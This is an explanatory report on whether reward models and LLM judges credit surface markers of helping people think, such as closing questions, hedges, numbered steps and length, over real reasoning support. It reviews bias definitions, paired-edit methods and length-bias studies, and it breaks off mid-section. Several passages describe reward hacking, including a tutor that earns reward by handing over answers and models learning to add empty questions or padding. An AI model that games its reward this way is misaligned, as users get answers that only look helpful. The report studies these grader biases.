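# Do reward models and LLM judges reward the look of helping people think?

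## How graders score answers, and what help with thinking means

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have to judge the quality of far more answers than people could read, so they use automatic graders for much of this work. Some graders are reward models, which developers train on human preferences to give each answer a numerical score. Others are LLM judges, which are language models given an answer and instructions for assessing it. Developers use the scores to train models and to compare them. But graders have only the text to go on, and some of what people want from an answer, including help with thinking, happens after they have read it.

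A pupil might ask what a shirt cost before a 20% discount if it costs £40 now. Reply A could be: "The sale price is 80% of the old price, so divide 40 by 0.8. The shirt cost £50. What do you think?" Reply B could be: "The £40 is what remains after the shop took a fifth off the old price. Work out what fraction of the old price that is, and you can get back to the whole." Reply A ends with a question, but only Reply B leaves the pupil something to think about, because the pupil still has to do the decisive step.

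A grader that rewards questions would score Reply A higher than Reply B, but so would a grader that rewards complete answers and ignores questions. A high score for Reply A would therefore not be enough by itself to show what had earned it. A grader that somehow tracked what the pupil learns would probably score Reply B higher, at least for a pupil who knows what a fraction is.

### How a grader arrives at a score

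Training a reward model starts from preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the answer that somebody preferred. The model has to turn these choices into a number for each answer, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as A's lead grows. A lead of 1 gives a probability of about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probability.

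*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives the scores for two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer is long, puts phrases in bold and invents an "autumn hormone". The other is short and correct. The reward model FsfairX scored the long answer −3.0312 and the short one −3.0468, so it slightly favoured the incorrect answer. The formula turns the difference of 0.0156 into a probability of about 0.504 that people would prefer the long answer.

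Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the other answer's in each pair, with the largest adjustments on the pairs where the model is most wrong. One person may have picked Reply B because it made her work, and another may have picked Reply A because it settled the matter, but the training data record only their choices, not their reasons. The model fits whatever features of the wording predict those choices. Its score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so the pupil with homework and the shopper who only wants to know the old price get the same ranking of the two replies, unless the prompt shows which of them is asking.

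An LLM judge scores answers according to written instructions, but habits from its own training also affect its judgments. A pointwise judge rates one answer at a time, while a pairwise judge picks between two. A model's win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons it wins. Shinoda and colleagues used both methods. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the language model gpt-4-turbo compared each answer with one of its own, and on MT-Bench, gpt-4o rated answers from 1 to 10. The choice of method could matter in the shirt example. A pairwise judge can see the £50 in the other reply and may count its absence from Reply B as a fault, while a pointwise judge given only Reply B has no fuller answer to compare it with.

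A rubric reward is based on a list of written criteria. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the share of criteria met, usually with more weight on some than on others. Rubrics are attractive because anyone can inspect the yes/no verdicts behind a score, which isn't possible with a single number like −3.03. Suppose a tutoring rubric has three criteria of equal weight: the information is correct, the reply asks the student a question, and the reply leaves the last step to the student. Reply A meets the first two, with the question "What do you think?", and Reply B meets the first and third, so each earns two thirds. Now add a fourth criterion, that the reply invites the student to reflect. A lenient judge would count Reply A's question as meeting this criterion too, so Reply A would earn three quarters and Reply B a half.

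Criteria can also concern an answer's substance. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) included two yes/no criteria in the training of a maths tutor. Their judge, the language model Qwen3.6-27B, read each dialogue as the student saw it and decided whether everything the tutor stated was correct and whether the tutor had refrained from handing over the solution. A tutor also failed the second criterion if its help made the remaining work trivial, even if it never wrote down the answer. Training penalised any dialogue that failed either criterion. Reply A should fail the second, despite its closing question.

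However the grader arrives at its score, training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the grader scores them, and the model's parameters are updated to make the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers can also use a grader to produce new preference pairs. Shinoda and colleagues had reward models score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, took the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and trained language models on these pairs. The pairs record which answer scored higher but not by how much, so a lead as small as the one in the autumn example would count as much as a large one.

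Training a model on one grader's choices can raise its scores from other graders. After training on FsfairX's choices, the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 49.7% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, up from 32.1%, and its MT-Bench rating rose from 7.34 to 7.64. Its answers also grew about a fifth longer. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench both use LLM judges, so these results don't measure what readers gained from the answers.

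Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. Macina and colleagues describe a case from earlier work on tutors. The reward depended on whether a simulated student could solve the tutored problem while still seeing what the tutor had said, so the easiest way to get a high reward was to tell the student the answer.

Developers keep using quick automatic scores because the alternatives are worse to train on. In their survey of tutoring systems, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) call frequent, fine-grained rewards "learnable but gameable". Later outcomes measure learning more closely, but they are noisy and in practice often come from simulated students. Quick scores need not encourage models to ask questions, either. Macina and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, argue that rewards for single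 answers favour immediate helpfulness, so asking a question that only proves useful several turns later lowers a model's score. If they are right, many graders would prefer Reply A for its £50 and give its question no credit. The same graders might score a reply poorly if it asked a real question but gave no answer.

### What counts as helping someone think

Reasoning support is the effect an answer has on how well a person reasons for themselves, compared with how well they would have reasoned without it. With Y for the quality of the person's own later reasoning, the support that an answer gives is

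E[Y with the answer] − E[Y without it]

where E stands for the average over people like this one. To estimate it for the shirt, a researcher could divide pupils at random into groups, show one group Reply A, another Reply B and a third nothing, and the next day set them all a new problem with the replies out of sight: a coat costs £60 after a 25% discount, so what did it cost before? If 40 in 100 pupils solved it after no reply and 55 in 100 after Reply B, the support from Reply B would be 15 percentage points. (The figures are made up.)

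The difference can be zero or negative. A pupil who copies down "£50" may be no better at the coat problem than before, and a pupil who would otherwise have solved the shirt problem after ten minutes of effort may be worse at the coat problem. Support also depends on who is reading, which is a problem for any grader that scores only the text. An answer can also be very good without giving any support. Reply A gave the shopper the old price, which was all she asked for.

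Learning research gives two reasons to expect that what a person produces matters more than what they read. The first is the assistance dilemma, which the learning scientists Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named in 2007. Giving a student information improves accuracy and saves time, while withholding it makes the student generate a solution and draw on what they already know. According to Macina and colleagues, a student who gets too little help struggles, and one who gets too much learns nothing because the tutor did the work. The dilemma has no general solution, and it does not make Reply B better for everyone. A pupil who has never met percentages may find Reply B useless, and the worked division in Reply A could get them started.

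The second is the ICAP account, which Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie set out in 2014. It sorts what learners do into four modes (interactive, constructive, active and passive) and predicts more learning in each mode than in the one listed after it. In the passive mode, the pupil reads that the sale price is 80% of the old one. In the active mode, the pupil does something with the material but adds nothing to it, such as underlining or copying the line. In the constructive mode, the pupil produces something that was not on the page, such as their own explanation of why adding 20% to £40 gives the wrong result. In the interactive mode, the pupil and a partner build on each other's reasoning. All four modes describe the learner's behaviour, so a question in the tutor's text changes the pupil's mode only if the pupil does something in response, and Reply A gives the pupil no reason to.

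Both accounts support an expectation that can turn out to be wrong. Adak and colleagues report on one tutor, a pair of language-model agents working through an editable script, that engaged students more strongly than reading did but gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning. Across the studies with human learners, they find that such tutors can improve learning, but that the benefits depend on how the teaching is structured, how much the learner engages, and how the researchers measure learning. Nearly all of this research concerns students doing exercises, whereas most people who ask a general assistant about a contract or a diagnosis are not doing an exercise. Applying the expectation to them is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

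Four textual signs often go with reasoning support, and they are the reasoning-support markers whose treatment by graders is at issue: questions, invitations to reflect, numbered lists of steps, and hedges. Each can do real work:

- A question helps when answering it makes the person carry out a step they would have skipped, as "What fraction of the old price is left after 20% off?" might for the pupil with the shirt.
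- An invitation to reflect helps when it gives the person something definite to examine, such as taking 20% off their own result to see whether £40 comes back.
- A numbered list of steps helps when it divides a task that is too large for the person into parts they can do and check themselves.
- A hedge, a phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, helps when it shows the person which part of the answer to verify before relying on it.

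The learning research most directly supports the first two, because they ask the reader to produce something. Adak and colleagues also describe Socratic tutoring, which teaches through guiding questions, as the best-studied approach. The case for lists and hedges rests more on common sense. A list can just as easily break down the whole problem and solve it for the reader, and hedging every sentence doesn't show which claims are less certain.

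All four are much easier to observe than the effect they go with, and researchers also evaluate teaching more often than its effects. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of tutoring systems. Of these, 77 (87.5%) evaluated the quality of the teaching, while 34 (38.6%) reported any later outcome for the learner or the task. The second figure is generous as a count of studies that measured learning, because success on a task also counts as an outcome. Adak and colleagues warn that keeping to a tutoring style, or to a limit on how much help to give, is no evidence that the learner benefits. Likewise, a grader's ability to recognise the Socratic style is no evidence that it can recognise whether an answer helps the learner.

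### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

Developers have published aims close to reasoning support, which gives them a reason to reward it. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. One is human agency, which means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, the proper use of a hedge. OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance in the same revision.

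The wording on agency goes further than OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to use and customise the tool. A person can have complete control of a tool without understanding its output. The practical difference may be small, though. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, and it is exploring new training methods to close the gap, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

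Neither version requires the assistant to teach in every conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which first presented the document, includes an example of a maths tutor told to give a 9th-grade algebra student hints one step at a time and withhold the answer. The developer who set up the tutor gave that instruction, whereas a user who asks a general assistant the same algebra problem has not.

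Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and conduct the company intends for its Claude models, treats reliance on the model as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude should just supply it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in their interest. By this standard, Reply A is right for the shopper and wrong for a pupil who has said she wants to learn percentages. Anthropic also rejects "hedge-everything" help and wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, so a hedge or a question deserves credit only if it is useful to the person.

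## When a preference for a marker counts as a bias

If a grader scores Reply A higher than the same reply without "What do you think?", it is rewarding a question that leaves the pupil nothing to work out. A higher score would be easier to defend if the question got the pupil to do part of the problem. Either result could look like a general preference for questions, so a definition of bias has to separate credit for asking a question from credit for the help the question gives.

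### The definition

A grader has a bias toward a marker if adding the marker raises the score while reasoning support stays the same. With r for the grader's score,

bias = E[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]

Here y₁ and y₀ are two answers to the same prompt x that give the reader equal support, and only y₁ contains the marker. They should also match in anything else that deserves credit, such as correctness. E is an average over the prompts and answers the researcher chose to study. The result is positive if the grader rewards the marker and negative if it penalises the marker. A pairwise judge gives no scores, so the equivalent is the share of these pairs in which it picks y₁, where one half means no bias.

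The table applies this to the shirt problem, with invented scores.

| | No support | Support |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | "The shirt cost £50." Score 2.0 | Reply B, which tells the pupil to work out the fraction. Score 2.4 |
| Marker | "The shirt cost £50. What do you think?" Score 2.6 | Reply B with its instruction turned into a question. Score 3.0 |

The question adds 0.6 to the score with or without the support, and the support adds 0.4 with or without the question. The empty answer, which has only the question, therefore scores 0.2 higher than the helpful answer, which has only the support. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the empty answer beats the helpful one about 55% of the time. A developer who always keeps the higher-scoring answer, as Shinoda and colleagues did when they built their preference pairs, would pick the empty one every time.

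This grader does reward support, and it gives its top score to the answer that has both support and a question. The bias would do little harm if models could learn to add support as easily as questions. But "What do you think?" fits almost any prompt, while useful support depends on what the pupil already knows, so models would probably learn to add the question first.

The two effects may not simply add. Suppose the helpful answer with the question scored 2.4 instead of 3.0. The question would then add 0.6 to the score of an empty answer and nothing to that of a helpful one, and the average effect over equal numbers of each would be 0.3. That average would understate the problem, because the credit does harm when the answer is empty. A researcher should report the effect separately for empty and helpful answers.

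### Correlation, evidence and shared taste

The simplest way to look for a bias is to compare the average scores of answers with and without the marker, but this also picks up the effect of whatever usually comes with the marker. For example, a set of 100 answers might include 40 with both the marker and support, 40 with neither, 10 with only the marker and 10 with only support. With the scores in the table, the marked answers average 2.92 and the unmarked ones 2.08, a gap of 0.84, although the marker itself adds only 0.6. A grader that adds 0.4 for support and nothing for the marker would still score the marked answers 0.24 higher on average.

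Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, make the same point about sentiment. If the negative answers in a collection also have more typos, comparing average scores can show a large effect of sentiment even when the reward model ignores sentiment.

A preference for marked answers can also be justified, because markers are evidence of support. In the collection of 100 answers, 80% of the marked ones give support and only 20% of the unmarked ones do, so a grader that could see only the question mark should prefer the marked answers. But a grader has the whole text, and the text of Reply A shows that the tutor solved the problem before asking the question. A grader that used questions only as evidence of support would give this one no credit. The evidence also gets weaker if developers train on it, because if a model ends every answer with "What do you think?", the question no longer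 helps a grader tell which of its answers give support.

Human raters may simply like questions. If they chose the marked answer in about 65% of pairs where both answers supported reasoning equally, a reward model that learned their choices accurately would score the marked answer about 0.6 higher. That lead would correctly predict what people pick, but it would still be a bias in a measure of reasoning support, because the marked answers did not help the people who picked them think any better.

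Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not separate these cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, however much of it there is, so the data alone cannot establish which features matter. The paper calls a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known. By this definition, a closing question is relevant if the true reward is what raters like, but the question in Reply A is spurious if the true reward is reasoning support. The definition is also relative to a particular collection of answers, so the same marker could be spurious in one collection and relevant in another.

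### Hard cases

Removing a question sometimes removes the help too. If a tutor's whole reply is "What fraction of the old price is left after 20% off?", deleting the question leaves the pupil with nothing. In the table, an edit like that lowers an answer's score from 3.0 to 2.0, and a researcher who attributed the whole drop to the marker would report a bias of 1.0 when it is 0.6. It is better to keep the task and change its form. "Work out what fraction of the old price is left" asks for the same step, so comparing it with the original isolates the effect of the question form, though not perfectly, because some pupils may respond more readily to a question than to an instruction.

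Rhetorical questions are an easier case. "So what did the shirt cost? It cost £50" gives the pupil no chance to answer, and deleting the question loses nothing, so scoring the text lower without it would normally be a sign of bias. In a long explanation, however, rhetorical questions that introduce the next point can make the text easier to follow, which deserves some credit for clarity.

Hedges are harder to edit because a hedge is part of what an answer claims. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user writes that a model scored 68% before an update, that its expected accuracy is now around 70%, and that results vary by about 2 percentage points between runs. The plain answer is that the user should expect around 70%. A rewritten answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that the result will stay close to that estimate, a figure with no basis in the prompt.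 Extra score for this hedge is a bias, whereas extra score for "give or take 2 points" would be deserved because it tells the user how far a single run might stray. An experiment that stripped every hedge from a set of answers would fail to separate the two kinds of hedge, and it would leave some answers overclaiming.

Reply A could set out its division in three numbered steps and leave the pupil nothing to do but copy. A grader might score that list highly because it is complete, and the shopper would agree. Preferring the list for its completeness is not a bias toward lists, though it may well work against reasoning support. To test whether the grader rewards the numbering itself, a researcher would compare the list with the same steps written as a paragraph, and would also have to check that the numbering doesn't make the steps easier to learn from.

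Suppose someone with a pan of oil on fire asks what to do, and the assistant asks what they think might smother the flames. The delay makes the answer worse, so a grader that marks it down isn't showing a bias against questions. Answers with and without the question differ in how quickly they help, which deserves credit here. Studies should therefore report a marker's effect separately for each type of request. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found, for example, that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B strongly favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mixture of prompts.

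### Paired edits and double rewriting

Researchers estimate the bias with paired edits, two versions of an answer that match as closely as possible except for the marker. A language model usually makes the edit, given an instruction such as "remove the closing question and change nothing else". The grader scores both versions, and the average difference between their scores is the estimate.

Even a good edit changes more than one thing. Adding "What do you think?" makes the answer four words longer, so a grader that favors longer answers would score it higher for its length alone. One control is to add four words that ask nothing, such as "That is the answer." Models that rewrite answers also tidy up the text. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. If the original answer has typos and the edited one doesn't, the difference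 in score includes the effect of correcting them.

Their solution is to rewrite twice. Instead of comparing the original with its edited version, they compare two texts that have both been through the rewriter. Write r for the score, remove(y) for the answer with the marker taken out and add(y) for the answer with the marker put in. For an answer y that already has the marker,

δ = r(add(remove(y))) − r(remove(y))

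and for an answer that lacks it,

δ = r(add(y)) − r(remove(add(y)))

The bias estimate is the average of δ over all the answers. Neither difference uses the original text, so if the rewriter always fixes typos, both texts in each comparison have clean spelling.

Reber and colleagues tested this on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, then scored the results with FsfairX, the reward model from the autumn-leaves example. One misspelt review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. After a second rewrite made the review start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and puts the effect of the vowel at −2.0, while the double-rewrite estimate compares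 the two rewrites and puts it at zero. As Reber and colleagues misspelt more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate and the comparison of averages both moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The correction also changes the results on ordinary text. In tests of several leading reward models, comparing averages gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than double rewriting did.

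Double rewriting assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same whichever way it edits, and that they add to the score without changing the marker's own effect. The first assumption is doubtful when the question itself provides the support. Suppose the rewriter starts with the answer in the table that has both the question and the support, which scores 3.0. Removing the question also removes the support, and the score falls to 2.0. When asked to put a question back, the rewriter might write "What do you think?", which raises the score to 2.6 and gives the correct estimate of 0.6. But it might instead write a question that makes the pupil work out the fraction. The score then returns to 3.0 and the estimate is 1.0, because the support was removed and restored along with the question. The scores can't show which of these happened, so somebody has to check whether the two texts give equal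 support.

*reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for analyzing reward models' internal workings, gives a reason not to replace the editing with that kind of analysis. It compares estimates of how much each internal component contributes to a score with how the score changes when researchers intervene on the component. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.256 for a Skywork reward model and −0.027 for another called ArmoRM, so a component's estimated contribution was no guide to its causal effect.

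### Getting a language model to look for biases

A researcher who uses paired edits has to know in advance which feature to test. The four markers are already known, but a grader may respond to something narrower or stranger than "questions" or "hedges". Several teams have therefore asked language models to propose features to test.

Wang and colleagues gave a language model several answers to a prompt, together with their rewards, and asked which features were more common in the high-scoring ones. They tested the proposed features with paired edits, kept the most promising, and had a language model write variations on them for another round. Both texts in a pair were rewrites of one original answer, one with the feature and one without, which guards against the tidying problem much as double rewriting does. They used rewriters from three companies for the final tests. They counted a feature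 as a bias if the reward model preferred the version with it while a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version without it.

The search, run on Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, produced 17 candidates on 7 of 20 topics. Of these, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest finding was a preference for three spaces between words. A chance typo in one sampled answer had led the search to typographical errors. The reward model gave lower scores to spelling mistakes and doubled words but higher scores to extra spaces, while the judge almost always preferred normal spacing. A handwritten list of features to test would probably have missed triple spacing, which is a good reason to search automatically.

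Two of the 17 candidates resemble the reasoning-support markers. One is a sentence beginning "What would change my view" in answers about politics. The other encourages people who believe a conspiracy theory to document their observations and gather evidence. This looks like an invitation to think for themselves, but it could just as easily lead them to look for confirmation of the theory. Under Wang and colleagues' method, whether it counts as a fault depends on Claude Sonnet 4.5's opinion of it.

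He and colleagues trained a language model to explain a reward model's preferences. It reads a prompt and two answers that the reward model has scored, then writes short descriptions of what may have earned the higher score, such as "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process". They first fine-tuned it on 4,825 examples of GPT-4o's explanations, then had it propose several explanations for each of 4,000 new pairs. To test each proposal, another language model added the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the reward rose in the first case and fell in the second. Explanations that passed became the preferred examples in a second round of training, and an equal number that failed became the rejected examples.

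The second round helped, but most explanations still failed at least one check. He and colleagues tested explainers built on three language models against three reward models, and between 38% and 48% of the explanations passed both checks, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. The checks are lenient because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If the two changes were independent coin flips, a quarter of explanations would pass. Each check compares an original with a single rewrite, so tidying in the rewrite can affect the result.

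One of their worked examples shows that the measured preference depends on exactly what the edit changes. The prompt is "Why are waves always on land?", and the proposed explanation is that the reward model, a small Skywork model, favours inviting the user to specify the type of wave. An edit meant to add this invitation to the weaker answer raised its score from −4.156 to −1.688. But that answer already ended with an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon, and the rewriter replaced it with a sensible one about which waves the user meant. The number of questions stayed the same, so the rise of 2.468 reflects a preference for a relevant question over an irrelevant one. In the stronger answer, the rewriter deleted a closing sentence that suggested the user specify the type of wave. The score fell from 4.625 to 4.312, which under the Bradley–Terry formula is a 58% preference for the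 version with the invitation. This edit comes closer to isolating the effect of an invitation, but it is a single case and it also shortened the answer. A request for clarification may also be useful to someone who asks a confused question.

In another example, the prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. One answer gives only v = 4, with "Confidence: 95%". The other sets out numbered steps, with a mistake in the first, and concludes that v = 24. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave the worked answer 4.812 and the bare answer 2.391. When the rewriter removed the step-by-step explanation, the worked answer's score fell by 3.586 points, to below that of the bare answer. Both final answers are wrong, and a student who followed the steps would learn bad algebra, so the higher score is hard to interpret as a reward for helping the student think. Some of it may be for length,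 since removing the steps removed most of the text.

He and colleagues also grouped the explanations of 100 pairs for RM-Mistral-7B into 15 general preferences. These include preferences for breaking a process into ordered steps and for pointing out uncertainty or false premises. None of the 15 is specifically about questions or invitations to reflect, although a preference for friendly, engaged conversation could cover some of them.

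A separate search of 50 pairs produced six suspected biases. One is "credibility through quantified uncertainty", a narrower form of pointing out uncertainty, which is among the general preferences and may well deserve to be rewarded. Another suspected bias is assertive wording, such as "you should expect" instead of "you can expect". A reward model may therefore give higher scores both to precise-looking hedges and to confident wording.

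He and colleagues also added the suspected features to the worse answers in a set of preference pairs and fine-tuned the reward models on the result. RM-Mistral-7B's score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so extra training explains most of that gain. On JudgeBiasBench, another test of bias, the targeted data raised the score from 69.0 to 74.5, while ordinary data raised it only to 70.1, so the suspected biases seem to capture something that general training misses.

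*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A language model rewrites the incorrect answer to display a suspected bias, and the bias counts as confirmed if the judge then makes more mistakes. The study confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models, and the judges' error rates rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points. That average is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept every bias that raised the error rate at all, then averaged the rise over the same test questions. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) also changes the wording while keeping the better answer better, but it looks for individual answers that a reward model ranks wrongly and does not try to name the bias behind the errors.

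All of these methods need a standard outside the grader, and that standard determines which biases they can find. None of the standards measures whether anyone reasons better. Wang and colleagues use the preferences of another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. He and colleagues keep a suspected bias only if the reward model disagreed with human raters about the original pair. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the raters both prefer responses that ask "What do you think?", either method could dismiss a bias toward that question as a legitimate preference. Lai and colleagues use correct answers, which would reveal the bias only if it led the judge to choose a wrong answer.

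### What an adequate experiment would need

An experiment on closing questions could start with a few dozen problems like the shirt one and four versions of the reply to each, one for each cell of the table. All four versions should be equally correct, about equally long, and rewritten by the same model.

Researchers would then have to run a randomised test with the coat problem to measure how much support each version gives people. Detecting a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of pupils who solve it takes about 170 pupils per group, by the usual formulas for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. The definition also requires showing that "What do you think?" leaves support unchanged. Showing that the question changes the share by less than 5 percentage points either way would take about 1,650 pupils per group. Nobody could do this for every answer that a grader scores.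 It would be more realistic to test a few standard wordings on people and then measure how graders treat those wordings across thousands of answers. This assumes that the wordings affect other readers in a similar way.

The experiment should include several graders, because a result for hedges from one reward model could easily be reversed in another. According to *reward-lens*, the Skywork model it examined penalises confident wording and formatting, while ArmoRM rewards both. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with overconfidence, length and sycophancy.

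The prompts should make clear what the person wants. Some should come from pupils who say they are learning, and others from shoppers who only need the price. A grader that gives "What do you think?" the same bonus in both cases is probably responding to the wording. Human raters should also choose between the same pairs of replies. If they prefer the marked versions about as strongly as a reward model does, the bias probably came from the preference data, and a model that fitted the data better would reproduce the bias more closely.

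## Length, lists and step-by-step wording

Numbering the steps of Reply A's division would make the reply longer, change its layout and make it sound more like a worked solution. Each of these changes can affect a grader's score, so a numbered list may score higher for reasons unrelated to breaking a problem into manageable parts. Researchers have tested length and layout far more thoroughly than questions or invitations to reflect.

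### A reward for length alone

By 2023, several teams had noticed that language models wrote longer answers after training on human preferences. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the apparent improvement from this training came from the extra length. They trained small Llama-7B models with reinforcement learning in three settings. WebGPT has general questions with preferences from human raters, Stack has technical questions with preferences taken from votes on Stack Exchange, and RLCD has conversations for which a language model wrote a better and a worse answer on request. Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

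The rewards rose too. To find out whether the answers had improved in ways other than length, Singhal and colleagues grouped them into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Higher rewards at a given length accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the answers had been close to the length limit from the start.

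They then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward based on length alone was 1 for an answer of the target length and 0.5 for an answer half as long. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models standing in for human raters compared the trained models' answers with answers from the model before this training. The model trained on length alone won 56% of these comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Models trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

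The simulated raters may favour long answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but length alone doesn't explain their choices. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers sampled from the original model gave longer text than length training did (141 tokens against 118), yet those answers won only 48% of comparisons. The training also penalised straying too far from the original model's way of writing. Without that penalty, the WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and their win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to add description instead. If so, rewarding length can produce more informative answers as long as something else prevents padding.

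The preference data favoured long answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the label in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. But among answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues followed each pair through training to see why. The reward models learned length easily but had difficulty learning whatever else the raters cared about. Their confidence stayed low on most pairs, and the few they ranked confidently were mostly ones where the longer answer had won. Their confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer had won.

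Balancing the data so that the longer answer won as often as it lost gave mixed results. On Stack, it produced answers of 148 tokens that beat those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation between length and reward, but the reward model ranked only 52.6% of pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

### Information and mere length

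Longer answers deserve some of the credit they get, because they often contain more information. Fein and colleagues, following earlier work by Hu and others, argue that length bias is more than a simple correlation, and that explaining it requires separating how desirable an answer is from how densely it packs information. Two additions to "The shirt cost £50" illustrate the difference. "Check: 20% of £50 is £10, which leaves £40" gives the pupil a way to test the result. "This was the price of the shirt before the shop reduced it" is longer and adds nothing. A grader should reward only the first. In ordinary preference data, length and information tend to increase together, so a reward model can learn to reward length instead of information.

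A solution to a maths problem can be made longer and still be correct. Fein and colleagues had the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 100 times. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The researchers measured how often a reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. If verbosity made no difference, this rate would be the same for the concise and verbose versions.

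| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, favors long answers. It can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they are about equally long, but it scores the correct one higher 84% of the time when that one is much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B scores the wrong solution higher in 19% of pairs when the correct one is concise and in 44% when it is verbose. The newer models' developers had curated their training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues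 conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

However, the rewriter was instructed to add explanation and context and to "detail each step thoroughly", so the newer models may be penalising detailed steps as well as surplus words. The rewriter was also a small model and could have introduced mistakes when it expanded the solutions, which would justify lower scores. Either way, the results are evidence against the idea that reward models always favour more step-by-step explanation.

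On RewardBench 2, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, the newer models still tend to give longer answers higher rewards, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These correlations may partly reflect better content in the longer answers, so they don't establish a bias. But a developer who had seen only the maths results could easily conclude that these models need a length bonus, add one, and get much longer answers on every kind of task.

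The last column of the table shows the effect of a correction inside the reward model. Before it gives a score, a reward model turns the text into a long list of numbers, its internal representation h. Fein and colleagues averaged the representations of the verbose solutions and those of the concise ones, took the difference between the two averages, and scaled it to length one. The result, p, is a direction that separates verbose from concise. They then removed the part of each representation that lies along p:

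h′ = h − (p · h) p

The number p · h measures how far the representation extends in that direction. The reward model computes its score from h′ instead of h and needs no retraining.

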